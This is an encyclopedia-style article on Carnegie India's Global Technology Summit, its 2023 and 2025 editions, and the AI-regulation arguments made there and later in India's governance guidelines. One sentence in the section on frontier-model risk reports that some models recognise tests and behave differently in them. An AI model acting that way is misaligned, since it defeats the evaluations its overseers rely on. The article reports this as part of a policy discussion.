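# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit: the December 2023 and April 2025 ("Sambhavna") editions

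## What the summit is and what the two editions consisted of

The Global Technology Summit is a conference on technology and geopolitics that Carnegie India holds with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It opened in 2016 and runs programmes on technology and society, political economy, and security studies, according to a self-description that the website NoticeBard posted for applicants to the 2023 summit. The organisers describe their aim on the series' web page, *Global Technology Summit*, as a framework of engagement that meets everyone's concerns without hindering technological progress. The summit consists of a few days of speeches, panels and private meetings among ministers, officials, company executives and scholars.

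The ministry's Policy Planning and Research Division co-hosts the summit, according to a report by the news agency ANI that ThePrint carried in December 2023. S. Jaishankar, India's external affairs minister, opened both editions. Each time, Rudra Chaudhuri, the director of Carnegie India, then interviewed him on stage in the summit's first conversation. Carnegie India calls the summit its own flagship event, while ANI, drawing on a ministry press release, called it India's flagship event.

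Each edition has a theme, a public programme that anyone can watch online, and closed sessions by invitation. Some of the closed sessions are Track 1.5 dialogues, which include both officials and non-officials. Outsiders learn about these meetings mostly from the summaries Carnegie India publishes afterwards.

### From Bengaluru to New Delhi, and the missing year

The summit began in 2016 in Bengaluru, the southern city at the centre of India's software industry. Polcumpally's *India's Race of Technology and Digitisation* (2022) records that it went online in 2020 and 2021. The 2021 edition had the theme "Global Meets Local", and its speakers included the British prime minister, Boris Johnson. The summit returned to a physical venue in 2022, this time in New Delhi. Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) gives the dates as 29 November to 1 December 2022 and the theme as "Geopolitics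 of Technology", which the organisers kept for 2023. The state government of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, still supported the 2022 edition, according to Asianet Newsable. The programmes draw on New Delhi's ministries and embassies. In April 2025, the German and EU ambassadors and Australia's high commissioner sat on panels.

The eighth edition took place on 4–6 December 2023 and the ninth on 10–12 April 2025. There was no summit in New Delhi in 2024, though people sometimes call the ninth the 2024 edition. Carnegie India offers a report for every year from 2016 to 2023 and one for 2025, a total of nine, which matches the numbering. It lists its October 2024 event under a separate series, the Innovation Dialogue.

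That event was smaller and took place in Bengaluru on 8–9 October 2024, again with the ministry as co-host. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2024* (2024) describes it as a way to reach technology communities outside Delhi, including engineers, start-ups and venture capitalists. The closed sessions covered the adoption of digital public infrastructure around the world, private innovation built on it, and approaches to AI safety. Participants in one closed workshop came from Africa, Southeast Asia, Europe and the Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States), according to the ANI report in ThePrint. The public sessions took up a single evening and consisted of a keynote by Seth Center, then the US State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and two panels, on digital transformation and on open-source AI for the Global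 South. Tata Trusts was the philanthropy partner, and Google was one of the dialogue partners.

The tenth edition ran in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026 under the theme Pravaah ("flow"), with 10 closed sessions and more than 25 public ones planned, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026) covers Jaishankar's speech at the summit. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) covers a panel with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who attended as chief global affairs officer of the AI company Anthropic. He had moderated an AI panel in December 2023 as president of the Carnegie Endowment.

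### Digital public infrastructure

Much of both programmes is about digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and firms build services. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, a national identity number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. A bank or a welfare office can check a person's identity against Aadhaar instead of building its own identity system. A customer can pay a shopkeeper through a UPI app that neither of their banks made. Nandan Nilekani, Infosys co-founder and founding chairman of the Aadhaar authority, speaks of "rails" that are open to every company in the market, according to Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025). The April 2025 agenda, Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit*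 (2025), also cites Brazil's payment system Pix and Estonia's data exchange X-Road.

The lawyer Rahul Matthan sets out a related theory of regulation in *The Third Way*, a book that had its own session in December 2023. He argues that a government that builds the shared systems can write its rules into their code, and that private firms can then innovate on top of them without worrying about breaking the law.

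DPI is on the agenda of a conference on geopolitics because India offers it to other countries. India promoted the term during its G20 presidency in 2023. By April 2025 there were results abroad to discuss. Noureddine Boutayeb, who heads a Moroccan foundation for pre-school education, said that Morocco had drawn on the Indian model for a digital identity system with 22 million people enrolled, and that the system had enabled free medical coverage for 11 million since 2022. A panel of officials and executives from Uganda, Nigeria, Malawi, the Dominican Republic, India and Morocco was more guarded, describing systems that do not connect with each other, funding that runs out and dependence on single vendors. Participants in a closed forum that month said that some governments hesitate to adopt what they see as an "India model", and that the EU worries about data protection and about cloud services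 under American control. According to Carnegie India's summary, the answer given there was that DPI is a modular approach and that each country keeps control of its own data.

### December 2023

The first day of the December 2023 summit introduced DPI and AI. The second covered the design and adoption of DPI, data protection, and national security. The third covered AI regulation, computing power, military uses of AI, and skills. ANI had reported that there would be more than 40 public sessions. The agenda, Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023), lists 50 items, or 42 without the video messages. Of the 50, 44 were on the second and third days.

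Five ministers spoke in person, going by the way the agenda marks remote speakers:

- S. Jaishankar, external affairs minister
- Rajeev Chandrasekhar, minister of state at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads India's AI policy
- Meenakashi Lekhi, minister of state for external affairs and culture
- Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, minister of state for external affairs and education
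- Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's minister of communication, technology and innovation

A minister of state in India is a junior minister, so Jaishankar was the only Indian cabinet minister who attended in person. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, sent a video message, as did Lithuania's vice minister of economy and innovation, Karolis Žemaitis. The advance notice had named Brazil among the countries sending ministers and senior officials, but both Brazilians on the agenda, the central bank governor and a data protection official, appeared remotely.

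The United States sent the largest foreign delegation. Seven serving American officials spoke in person, including Jonathan Finer, the principal deputy national security advisor, and Thea Rozman Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. The head of NASA sent a video.

### April 2025

The April 2025 summit had a shorter public programme and more closed-door activity than the December 2023 edition. Its first day, 10 April, had no public sessions. Carnegie India counts 98 speakers, more than 180 closed-door participants and 2,002 in-person attendees, and calls it the best-attended edition so far. Its report gives both about 2.7 million video views, more than half of them through ANI, and a "total viewership" of over 8 million, without explaining the difference.

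Two of the eight closed discussions were Track 1.5 dialogues between India and the United States, one on AI infrastructure and one on the supply of active ingredients for medicines. The other six dealt with India's plans for its own AI summit, DPI, civil nuclear cooperation, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, geopolitics, and AI in farming. On 9 April, the day before the main summit, Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation for transatlantic cooperation, held a forum for senior officials, companies and think tanks from India, Europe and the United States. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, opened the forum, which met under the Chatham House Rule. The rule lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. Carnegie India nevertheless published a summary of Misri's remarks under his name, presumably with his agreement.

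Jaishankar and Piyush Goyal, the commerce and industry minister, were the only ministers who took part in the April 2025 edition, both in person and both from India. No MeitY minister appears on the agenda, but the ministry sent five civil servants, led by its secretary, S. Krishnan. In December 2023 a politician set out the government's view of AI rules, whereas in April 2025 a civil servant gave the equivalent speech, which affects how much weight the statements can be given.

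The April 2025 summit, held less than three months into the second Trump administration, also listed no serving US official for any public session. The American position on the public record therefore comes from people who had left government or had never been in it. Tarun Chhabra, who attended in 2023 as a senior director at the National Security Council, returned as a former official and explained American chip policy to the audience. US officials did attend the closed Track 1.5 dialogue on AI infrastructure.

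### What the sessions were about

A count of the two public agendas gives a rough idea of the balance between subjects.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items on the public agenda | 50 | 27 |
| Video messages among them | 8 | 1 |
| Title names AI | 15 | 7 |
| Title names DPI | 8 | 5 |
| Subject is relations between states | 8 | 10 |

One item in each year mentions both AI and DPI, and Nilekani spoke at both. Deciding what belongs in the last row takes some judgement. The row includes geopolitics, national security, export controls, technology partnerships, trade and space security, and excludes ministers' speeches and the two sessions on military AI, which are in the AI row. Only four titles in 2023 and two in 2025 contain the word "geopolitics".

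AI's share fell slightly, from 30 per cent to 26. Krishnan's keynote, which the agenda lists without a title, was also about AI. DPI rose from 16 per cent to 19, and relations between states rose from 16 per cent to 37, even though it was the 2023 edition that had geopolitics in its theme, while the 2025 edition was named after "possibilities". The change of government in Washington is surely part of the reason, since the April 2025 programme had a panel on the new American tariffs and two sessions on the state of US-India technology cooperation.

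### Who supports it, and what comes out

Carnegie India lists the supporters of the April 2025 summit in its report, but not what they gave. Tata Trusts was the philanthropy partner. The eleven corporate "summit partners" were Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. All except Qualcomm had speakers on the public agenda, sixteen people in total, or roughly one speaker in six. They were the majority on some panels. Of the seven speakers in the main session on the promise of AI, four worked for summit partners, one came from a foundation that was a "knowledge partner" of the event, and two were government officials. Eight of the eleven companies also had speakers at the December 2023 summit.

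Published criticism of this arrangement, or of the ministry's role in it, is scarce. The closest is a paper on the 2021 edition by Polcumpally, a researcher who had attended most of the summits. Polcumpally argues that data policy needs a state-led discussion that includes civil society and universities, and that this should not happen "in closed rooms". The remark was about policymaking in general, and the paper does not object to the sponsors or the ministry, but it is relevant to the summit because the public could not attend the talks closest to actual policy.

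As a safeguard, Carnegie states at the foot of its web pages that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues". This covers speakers' opinions but not the choice of speakers, and it fits a little awkwardly with the 2025 report, in which Carnegie India prints several pages of recommendations that it says "emerged from the discussions". One of them, from the closed dialogue on AI infrastructure, is that India and the United States should promote American open-weight models together and keep them free of export controls. Meta, a summit partner, makes such models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The report mentions "industry representatives" in that dialogue but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether a sponsor helped shape the recommendation.

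The summit produces speeches and recordings, followed by a report. After the 2022 edition, Carnegie India's scholars also wrote a set of short commentaries, *Global Technology Summit 2022 Action Points* (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023), drawing lessons from the closed discussions. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 edition produced a communiqué or a signed agreement, and their agendas contain no negotiating sessions.

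The recommendations in the 2025 report need careful handling because three of the headings are in the wrong place. The headings for the advice on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and the advice on critical infrastructure are swapped, and a list about norms in cyberspace is headed "Future of DPI".

Before the December 2023 edition, Konark Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, spoke of the summit's "agenda-setting role" in a statement quoted in India Education Diary's *Geopolitics of Technology takes centre stage*. This is an organiser's claim, and because the summit has no agreed text, the only way to test it is to compare what people argued on stage with what governments later did.

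## How AI should be regulated: the arguments of December 2023

The December 2023 summit fell between two larger meetings on AI. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. As it opened, 28 countries and the EU agreed on the "need for international action", according to The Jordan Times. On 12 December New Delhi was to host the annual meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body of 29 member countries that supports research and practical projects on AI. The EU was also finishing its AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and puts heavy duties on the high-risk ones. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act on 8 December, two days after the Carnegie summit closed, Storyboard18 reported.

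By the December 2023 summit, India had not yet decided how to regulate AI. A week earlier, *AI for All, Beyond the Global North* (Sharma and Ramann, 2023) described three approaches. The United States, the UK and Japan leaned towards self-regulation and guiding principles, the EU, Canada and Brazil leaned towards formal legislation, and China leaned towards precise rules for particular technologies. Sharma, who co-convened the summit, and Ramann, a technology lawyer, thought India might build its own regime. They advised India to define its approach before helping to write common rules.

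### The Indian government's position

Rajeev Chandrasekhar set out the government's view on 6 December in a conversation with Evan Feigenbaum of the Carnegie Endowment. He based his case on growth. He called AI the most significant invention of our times and expected the digital economy to rise from 11 per cent of India's GDP to 20 per cent by 2026, according to Nagaland Tribune's *India does not believe in adopting a 'one-size-fits-all model'* (2023), which reprints the government's press text. A country with that much to gain would lose a lot if rules scared developers off. Chandrasekhar thought such rules likely because governments "tend to overreact", as CIOTechOutlook's *India Should Embrace AI's Potential Says IT Minister* (2023) quotes him. He said India would not look at AI only "through the prism of safety and trust", but he still wanted guardrails, as long as they were easy to understand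 and enforce.

Five weeks earlier, at Bletchley Park, Chandrasekhar had used the same word rather differently. He said India saw AI through "a prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability", according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He also warned that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation once before, with social media, which had led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation.

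The two speeches are mostly consistent. Later in November, Chandrasekhar said India had already argued in the UK against demonising technology until "we regulate it out of existence", as DT Next's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* reports. On 6 December, he said India was moving from self-regulation to holding platforms legally accountable for safety. His examples were deepfakes, misinformation and the general toxicity of the internet. He seems to have wanted firm laws for the platforms that spread harm and more freedom for the people who build AI.

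The speeches conflict on timing. Chandrasekhar warned governments against falling behind innovation, which is a reason to legislate early on thin evidence, and against overreacting, which is a reason to wait. He gave no way of choosing between the two. At a conference in Bengaluru in mid-December, he favoured acting early. According to Storyboard18, he said that governments had to move away from light-touch regulation and that the "self-regulation train" had left long ago. On 4 December, Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary in Chandrasekhar's ministry, had asked for "light-touch regulation".

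Singh was speaking to a reporter on the sidelines of the summit, for ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI, says MeitY official* (2023). He had just sat on a panel about the future of AI with Seth Center of the US State Department, Stefan Schnorr of Germany's digital ministry, Emran Mian of Britain's technology department, and executives from Google, Salesforce and Microsoft. Carnegie India had asked the panel whether the world could converge on AI rules. ThePrint reported Singh's answer but none from the other three governments. He thought the G7, the G20, the United States and the Bletchley summit had all produced texts with common elements, and that someone now had to combine them.

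Singh also said that India judged AI "from the point of user harm", meaning whether a product hurts the person using it. This test works well for a biased hiring tool but less well when the victim never used the system, for instance if a model helped somebody attack a power grid.

Chandrasekhar summarized India's position as a hybrid that would take the freedom of the market from the United States and the priority of citizens' rights from the EU, as Patel (2023) reported the same day in *Hybrid EU-US model of AI regulation is the best approach for India*. His summary made the aims fairly clear but named no duties that a company would have to meet. India's government took nearly two more years to publish guidelines that filled in the detail.

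### Who carries the duties, and what the rules are for

The most detailed debate came later on 6 December, in a panel called "Intelligent Regulation of AI", moderated by Carnegie India scholar Amlan Mohanty. The Indian technology-policy site MediaNama published a long account of the panel.

Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of privacy and data policy, wanted AI rules to distinguish between the developer, who builds a model, the deployer, who puts it into a product, and the user. She borrowed the idea from privacy law. The EU's data protection regulation separates the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf, and India's data protection act of 2023 makes a similar distinction. If a bank screens loan applications with a model it has bought, and the model unfairly turns down people from one district,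 the fault may lie in the developer's training data or in the way the bank set the model up. A law that makes "the AI company" liable leaves both firms unsure which of them is responsible. Claybaugh said that clear roles would give businesses certainty.

Meta stood to benefit from a division by role, which would move part of the burden to the other firms that deploy the models it gives away. The idea is still sound, because a developer cannot supervise every product that strangers build on a model anyone can download.

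Indian officials later addressed liability for AI in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025 (News On AIR, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025). The drafting committee recommended that liability depend on an organisation's function, the level of risk and the care it took. It also found a gap in the Information Technology Act of 2000, which protects an "intermediary" from liability for other people's content. The definition is broad enough to include search engines and even cyber cafés. But an intermediary loses the protection if it modifies the content, and a generative model produces content of its own. The committee concluded that many AI systems probably lack this protection and that the act needs amending to make their position clear.

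Four of the eleven people on the committee's list had spoken at the December 2023 summit: Singh, Mohanty, the lawyer Rahul Matthan and the committee's chair, Balaraman Ravindran. Where the guidelines match what these four had argued, the match is weak evidence that their arguments were right and mainly shows that they had influence with the government.

Matthan argued on the panel that the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, thinks about "regulation to enable benefit". India had put its effort into rules that set out the terms on which people may use data safely, rather than rules that forbid uses of data. Matthan said India would do itself a disservice if it failed to write rules that let it take advantage of AI.

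The guidelines contain a worked example of this approach, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). It began in Indian finance, where it represents a customer's consent as a digital token and lets data move only with that consent. Applied to AI training, the same design would let an auditor check how a developer had used personal data. The committee acknowledges that privacy-protecting techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and that a system for controlling training data has little control over what the finished model does.

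Johanna Weaver, who founded the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University, drew a similar contrast, saying that in the past year the Global South had talked mostly about AI's opportunities and the Global North mostly about its risks. This contrast does not fully fit India. Nivruti Rai, who ran the government's investment agency, told the same summit that bias, manipulation and malware made a legal framework necessary. Six days later Narendra Modi, the prime minister, spoke at the GPAI meeting about deepfakes, data theft and terrorists with AI tools, according to narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit* (2023).

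Carnegie India set up another panel that day to get past what it called "either/or exaggerations" about AI that either play down its risks or overstate them. Three of the six speakers worked for Meta, Google and SAP. The others came from the OECD, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whose speaker, Ravindran, later chaired the drafting committee. The panel received little press coverage.

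### Whether anyone can estimate the risk of a frontier model

Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic, defended risk-based regulation, in which rules grow stricter as the estimated risk of a system rises. He said Anthropic released its models when the risks were low, but first tested them and made them safer when the risks might be higher. This approach is attractive because it lets a harmless writing aid reach people quickly while delaying a model that might help build a weapon so that it can be scrutinized.

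Weaver called the risk-based model "fundamentally flawed" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. She argued that risk is a calculation of probability, and that nobody can calculate it for these models because nobody can predict how they will behave.

Her conclusion follows from her premise, but unpredictability comes in degrees. A developer can ask a model for dangerous instructions ten thousand times and count how often it complies, which gives a usable rate for requests of that kind. That rate doesn't cover requests that nobody thought to try. One successful attempt proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked badly.

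People in the field knew this well before the summit. Carnegie India's *Closed-door Discussion on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2023), a summary of a meeting held that June, records the view that no amount of auditing can guarantee a model's behaviour, because someone could always find a "jailbreak", a way round its safeguards. The participants still saw a use for audits, and wanted regulators to weigh a system's benefits against its risks and the cost of the audit. Because regulators understood so much less than developers, the participants also suggested a government-licensed technical body to act as an intermediary between the two. Researchers have since found that some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, which supports Weaver's case.

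A regulator can avoid part of her objection by sorting models by something other than how likely they are to do harm. On 12 December, Modi asked for audits that would label AI tools red, yellow or green according to their capabilities. The final AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This threshold lets a regulator decide which models deserve scrutiny without first estimating how likely they are to do harm. But it is a crude measure, since a smaller model can also be dangerous, and the developer of a model above the threshold must then assess and reduce its risks, which are still difficult to estimate.

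India's drafting committee accepted Weaver's premise but only part of her conclusion. It wrote that AI systems can evolve in ways that are "difficult to fully predict" and that people may lose control of them. Its remedies include human review of critical decisions and automatic circuit breakers for systems, such as high-speed trading, that move too fast for a person to follow. None of these remedies requires predicting what a system will do. But the committee also wants an Indian scheme for classifying risks, which it would base on "empirical evidence of harm" from a national database of AI incidents. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* described the whole document as risk-based. A record of past incidents can show how often chatbots give bad medical advice, but not the likelihood of the unprecedented disasters that Weaver's argument is mainly about.

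Weaver said that existing law already applies to AI and could fill the gaps that risk-based rules leave. Her answer has a similar weakness, because much of that law punishes or compensates after the harm is done, which is little use if the harm is very large or impossible to undo.

By 16 December, Chandrasekhar was instead arguing that the same uncertainty made a global framework urgent, because AI would change within six to nine months in ways "we may not anticipate", according to India Bureaucracy's *Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar Engages in a Fireside Chat* (2023).

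### Common rules or national ones

The companies worried most about regulatory fragmentation, where countries' rules differ so much that a product lawful in one cannot be sold in another. Sellitto warned that some countries might not get access to the leading models, which would affect trade and security. Markham Erickson of Google added that safety rules in one country affect people in others, and he wanted governments to agree on high-level principles first.

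Marcus Bartley Johns, who handled regulatory affairs in Asia for Microsoft, said that fragmented regulation slows the spread of AI, including the spread of good ideas from India to other countries. He said it also hurts small firms, because investors hold back when they don't know what the rules will be in a year or two. Johns also mentioned foreign influence campaigns, which AI can make worse and which no country can deal with alone.

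The point about investors is good, but it is about uncertainty more than fragmentation. A country can keep unusual rules steady for a decade, and a start-up that sells only in India needs to know only India's rules. Differences between countries start to cost it money when it expands abroad. Large companies that already sell everywhere bear that cost first, which is a reason to be careful with their estimates of it.

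Claybaugh disagreed with the other companies because she did not think one set of rules could fit every country. She thought each government should look for gaps in its own laws on privacy, copyright and bias and adapt those laws to AI.

India's government argued both against a single model for regulating AI and for a common global approach. Chandrasekhar said on 6 December that there was no one-size-fits-all model, and in the same conversation he asked the world to agree on a common protocol within six months, in time for the next safety summit in South Korea. Singh wanted "one global policy". These positions are compatible if the common rules cover only a few areas. Participants in Carnegie India's June meeting had already suggested which areas those might be. They thought countries would never agree on content moderation but would want the same approach to catastrophic risks, and might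 reach agreement in an industry like aviation, which crosses borders anyway.

Even so, the people asking for a global framework wanted different things from it. Singh's list of principles that needed worldwide consensus included access to computing power and to secure datasets, alongside unbiased algorithms and ways of assessing AI systems. The companies wanted rules that would let them sell the same model in every country, while Singh was asking in part for a share of the technology and the means to build models in India, so a framework could easily satisfy one side and disappoint the other.

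At first the government seemed to be making progress. Twenty-eight countries adopted a declaration on AI risks at the GPAI meeting, and Chandrasekhar told reporters that most countries were coming to agree with India that technology should be safe and trusted, according to Lokmat Times' *Most countries agreeing what India was saying on Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2023). But the Korean summit of May 2024 produced declarations and voluntary promises from companies, not a common protocol.

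According to the drafting committee's survey of other countries, by November 2025 the EU had a statute with risk tiers, South Korea had a risk-based law with fines, and Japan had a law that relied on non-binding guidelines. Singapore had kept to voluntary testing, and the UK had left the matter to its existing regulators. Singh's view had also changed. Manifest Media's *For AI in India, we don't feel the need for stringent regulations* (2025) reports that in March 2025 he saw no need for stringent rules like the EU's. Nidhi Singh, a researcher at Carnegie India, said while introducing one of its podcasts in 2026 that four global AI summits had tried to build a consensus and that each had shifted the conversation in unexpected ways.

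The rules became national, as Claybaugh had expected. The committee's survey doesn't show whether this slowed the spread of AI, as Johns predicted, because it lists laws without measuring their effects. Sharma and Ramann's advice looks better with hindsight, because India asked for a global framework almost two years before it had written its own.

### When self-regulation should become law

In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against regulating too soon. He compared the fear of AI to earlier panics about video games and bicycles (Hogg 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to…*). Sellitto was more open to regulation at the summit, arguing that companies should begin by regulating themselves and that governments should eventually turn the same practices into legal requirements for more powerful systems.

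There is a decent case for starting with voluntary standards and legislating later. Companies can find out which tests are useful before a legislature fixes them in law, and a bad voluntary standard is easier to correct than a bad statute. The drawbacks are that the regulated firms write the first draft of the rules and that no date is set for legislation.

Weaver and Claybaugh both pointed out that the choice is less stark than it sounds, because AI companies already have to obey the law. According to the guidelines, India's criminal code and Information Technology Act cover deepfakes that impersonate someone, and its data protection act governs the use of personal data to train a model without consent. The committee also gives an example of a possible gap. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion, but an AI model that reads medical scans might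 reveal it anyway. The committee said it was urgent to review the statutes one by one for such gaps.

The committee wrote that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks". It recommended voluntary commitments, with rewards such as public certification and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity. DW quotes Mohanty contrasting this approach with the EU's "strict, rule-based obligations". Some of the voluntary measures may become mandatory "as the industry matures", and the action plan lists new laws under the long term.

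The Indian committee ties legal duties to the maturity of the industry, whereas Sellitto would have tied them to the power of the system. Under his approach, a very capable model from a young company would face legal duties at once. Under the committee's, such a model could appear long before the industry matured and the duties applied. The EU's AI Act is closer to Sellitto's approach and came faster than he may have expected. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

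India has made some binding rules on deepfakes and other AI-generated content. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, lists these new 2026 rules, with faster deadlines for taking such content down. They are close to the legal accountability for platforms that Chandrasekhar described in December 2023, and to Singh's test of harm to users. Developers of frontier models face lighter requirements. The guidelines encourage safety testing but do not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

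## What AI policy should aim at: the arguments of April 2025

Two events early in 2025 shaped the AI sessions of the April summit. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones on standard tests of ability at a fraction of their cost. DeepSeek said it had used fewer and less advanced chips, because American export controls kept the best ones out of China. In February, France and India co-hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the intergovernmental series that began at Bletchley Park, and India became the next host. About 60 countries, including India and China, signed the Paris statement, as Carnegie India notes in the April agenda, but the United States and Britain did not.

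India therefore had to decide what its own AI summit was for. Between the December 2023 and April 2025 editions of the Global Technology Summit, the main argument shifted from how to regulate AI to what a government should want from it.

### Benefit first

S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, set out the government's view in a keynote on 12 April. He described the earlier summits as moving from worries about safety towards tangible results. He wanted India's summit to go further in that direction and to address the cost of AI and shortages of computing power and skilled people. He said the government's AI Mission had already deployed 15,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and put more than 300 open datasets on a platform called AI Kosh. These figures measure inputs, which help people such as farmers only once somebody builds services with them.

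Krishnan said regulation "should not be about guardrails that throttle opportunity", according to ThePrint's *‘Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race’* (2025). He wanted it to enable "meaningful, safe and wide-scale deployment", so he saw safety as a quality of the services India would roll out. He also warned against judging the coming summit by the investment it attracted, because "if you chase investment numbers, you won't get enough conversions".

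Nandan Nilekani agreed about the aim but expected it to be much harder to achieve. In his keynote the day before, "AI: A Reality Check", he said that people forgive human error more easily than machine error. Society accepts hundreds of thousands of road deaths, but if one autonomous car kills someone, its maker goes "back to the drawing board for two years" (Entrepreneur India, *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI*). He said an error rate of one or two per cent can hurt a company that puts its brand behind an AI product, and that government is harder still because ministries guard their data from each other. He recommended picking narrowly defined uses that add to people's skills.

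Nilekani also said that for AI to work in India, it should cost one rupee, then a little over one American cent, per inference. An inference is one run of a trained model, roughly the work of answering one question. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it, so in a country of 1.4 billion people the cost of inference matters more. If a billion people each asked one question a day, one rupee per question would come to 365 billion rupees a year, or more than $4 billion. At ten rupees per question, the total would be above $40 billion, and it is hard to see who would pay that for users who are mostly poor.

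Only models with few parameters, the values a model learns in training, were that cheap at the time, according to The Hindu's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought*. Small models cost less to run because they do less arithmetic for each word they produce. They usually know less about the world but can be good at one job, so they suit both the low price and the preference for narrow uses. Narrow uses are also easier to check. A team can compare a crop-advice tool's answers with what agronomists already know, but nobody can list all the right answers for a general assistant.

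The target is imprecise, since a long spoken conversation takes far more computing than a one-line answer. It was also still some way off in February 2026, when, according to Lokmat Times, Nilekani said at India's AI Impact Summit that the cost of inference "has to drop dramatically".

Nilekani and Krishnan disagreed about whether India needs its own models. Krishnan listed foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, among the government's priorities. Business Today's *'India won’t lag behind in AI...'* (2025) reports that Nilekani said people should not worry that nobody in India had built one. He thought DeepSeek had helped turn models into a commodity, so India could switch to a new one whenever it liked. His argument is good as long as foreign suppliers keep selling, or giving away, their models. But switching would take more work than he suggested, because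 a team would have to test the new model for accuracy and bias in every language it serves.

The panel on DeepSeek, whose speakers included Shikoh Gitau of the African technology company Qhala and Amith Singhee of IBM, saw the Chinese model as proof that a country can compete with a limited budget and local talent. People in Africa had celebrated it for that reason. The panel wanted India to fund its AI mission properly, cut bureaucracy and put innovation ahead of "excessive regulation". It also thought people should judge AI systems by their real-world impact rather than benchmark scores.

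The last point is right about the goal, but impact is slow to show and hard to measure, and a health ministry choosing between two models needs some evidence before patients use either. DeepSeek became famous because of its benchmark scores. It is also uncertain how far other countries can copy its low costs. Rival companies said that DeepSeek had used "distillation", training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they were right, part of the low cost depended on another company's expensive model. DeepSeek also had the backing of a hedge fund that did not need quick profits, which few start-ups in India or Africa have.

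Two smaller sessions covered what AI would need to be useful in practice. At a closed workshop on farming, companies said that advice had to account accurately for small differences in soil and climate, be in the farmer's own language, and add nothing to production costs. These demands conflict, because adapting a tool to each district costs money that only that district's farmers can repay. Speakers on an energy panel were more hopeful. They argued that efficient models reduce both environmental damage and running costs, and mentioned small solar-powered data centres that use no water for cooling.

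### Governance as a condition of benefit

Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, who shared a panel with Krishnan after the keynote, said innovation alone does not guarantee progress and governance has to direct AI towards "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education. At Bletchley Park, "existential" had described risks that might end humanity. Verdier accepted the Indian government's list of goals but doubted that the market would achieve them unaided. A company earns more from an office assistant for rich customers than from a diagnostic tool for a rural clinic, even if the clinic's patients need the tool more. His argument supports public spending and public direction at least as much as it supports restrictions.

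Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology, wanted a common global framework. In a video message he warned that separate national strategies would deepen digital divides and leave the Global South on the margins. Carnegie India records five principles that he thought should guide AI governance:

- inclusivity
- the public interest
- responsible data governance
- collaboration among governments, companies and civil society
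- consistency with the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals

Few governments would object to any of these, which is partly why they are useful in diplomacy, but a regulator could not use them to decide a difficult case. For example, a hospital's plan to train a model on patient records without asking each patient may serve the public interest but conflict with responsible data governance. Gill put more weight on institutions that could work out such details, and welcomed plans for an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance under the UN.

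The panel "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence" also asked for rules that match across borders. It cited as examples the EU's AI Act, which is a binding law, and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 countries drew up for developers of advanced AI. A government following the panel's advice would still have to choose between the two. The speakers worried that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would destroy many jobs by 2030, and asked for investment in retraining.

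The panel's request for accessible safety tools was more practical, since small firms and poorer governments often cannot afford to test the models they buy. The panel used "safety" mainly to mean freedom from bias. Bias is a real problem for a bank or a hospital, but it was only a small part of what "safety" had covered at Bletchley Park.

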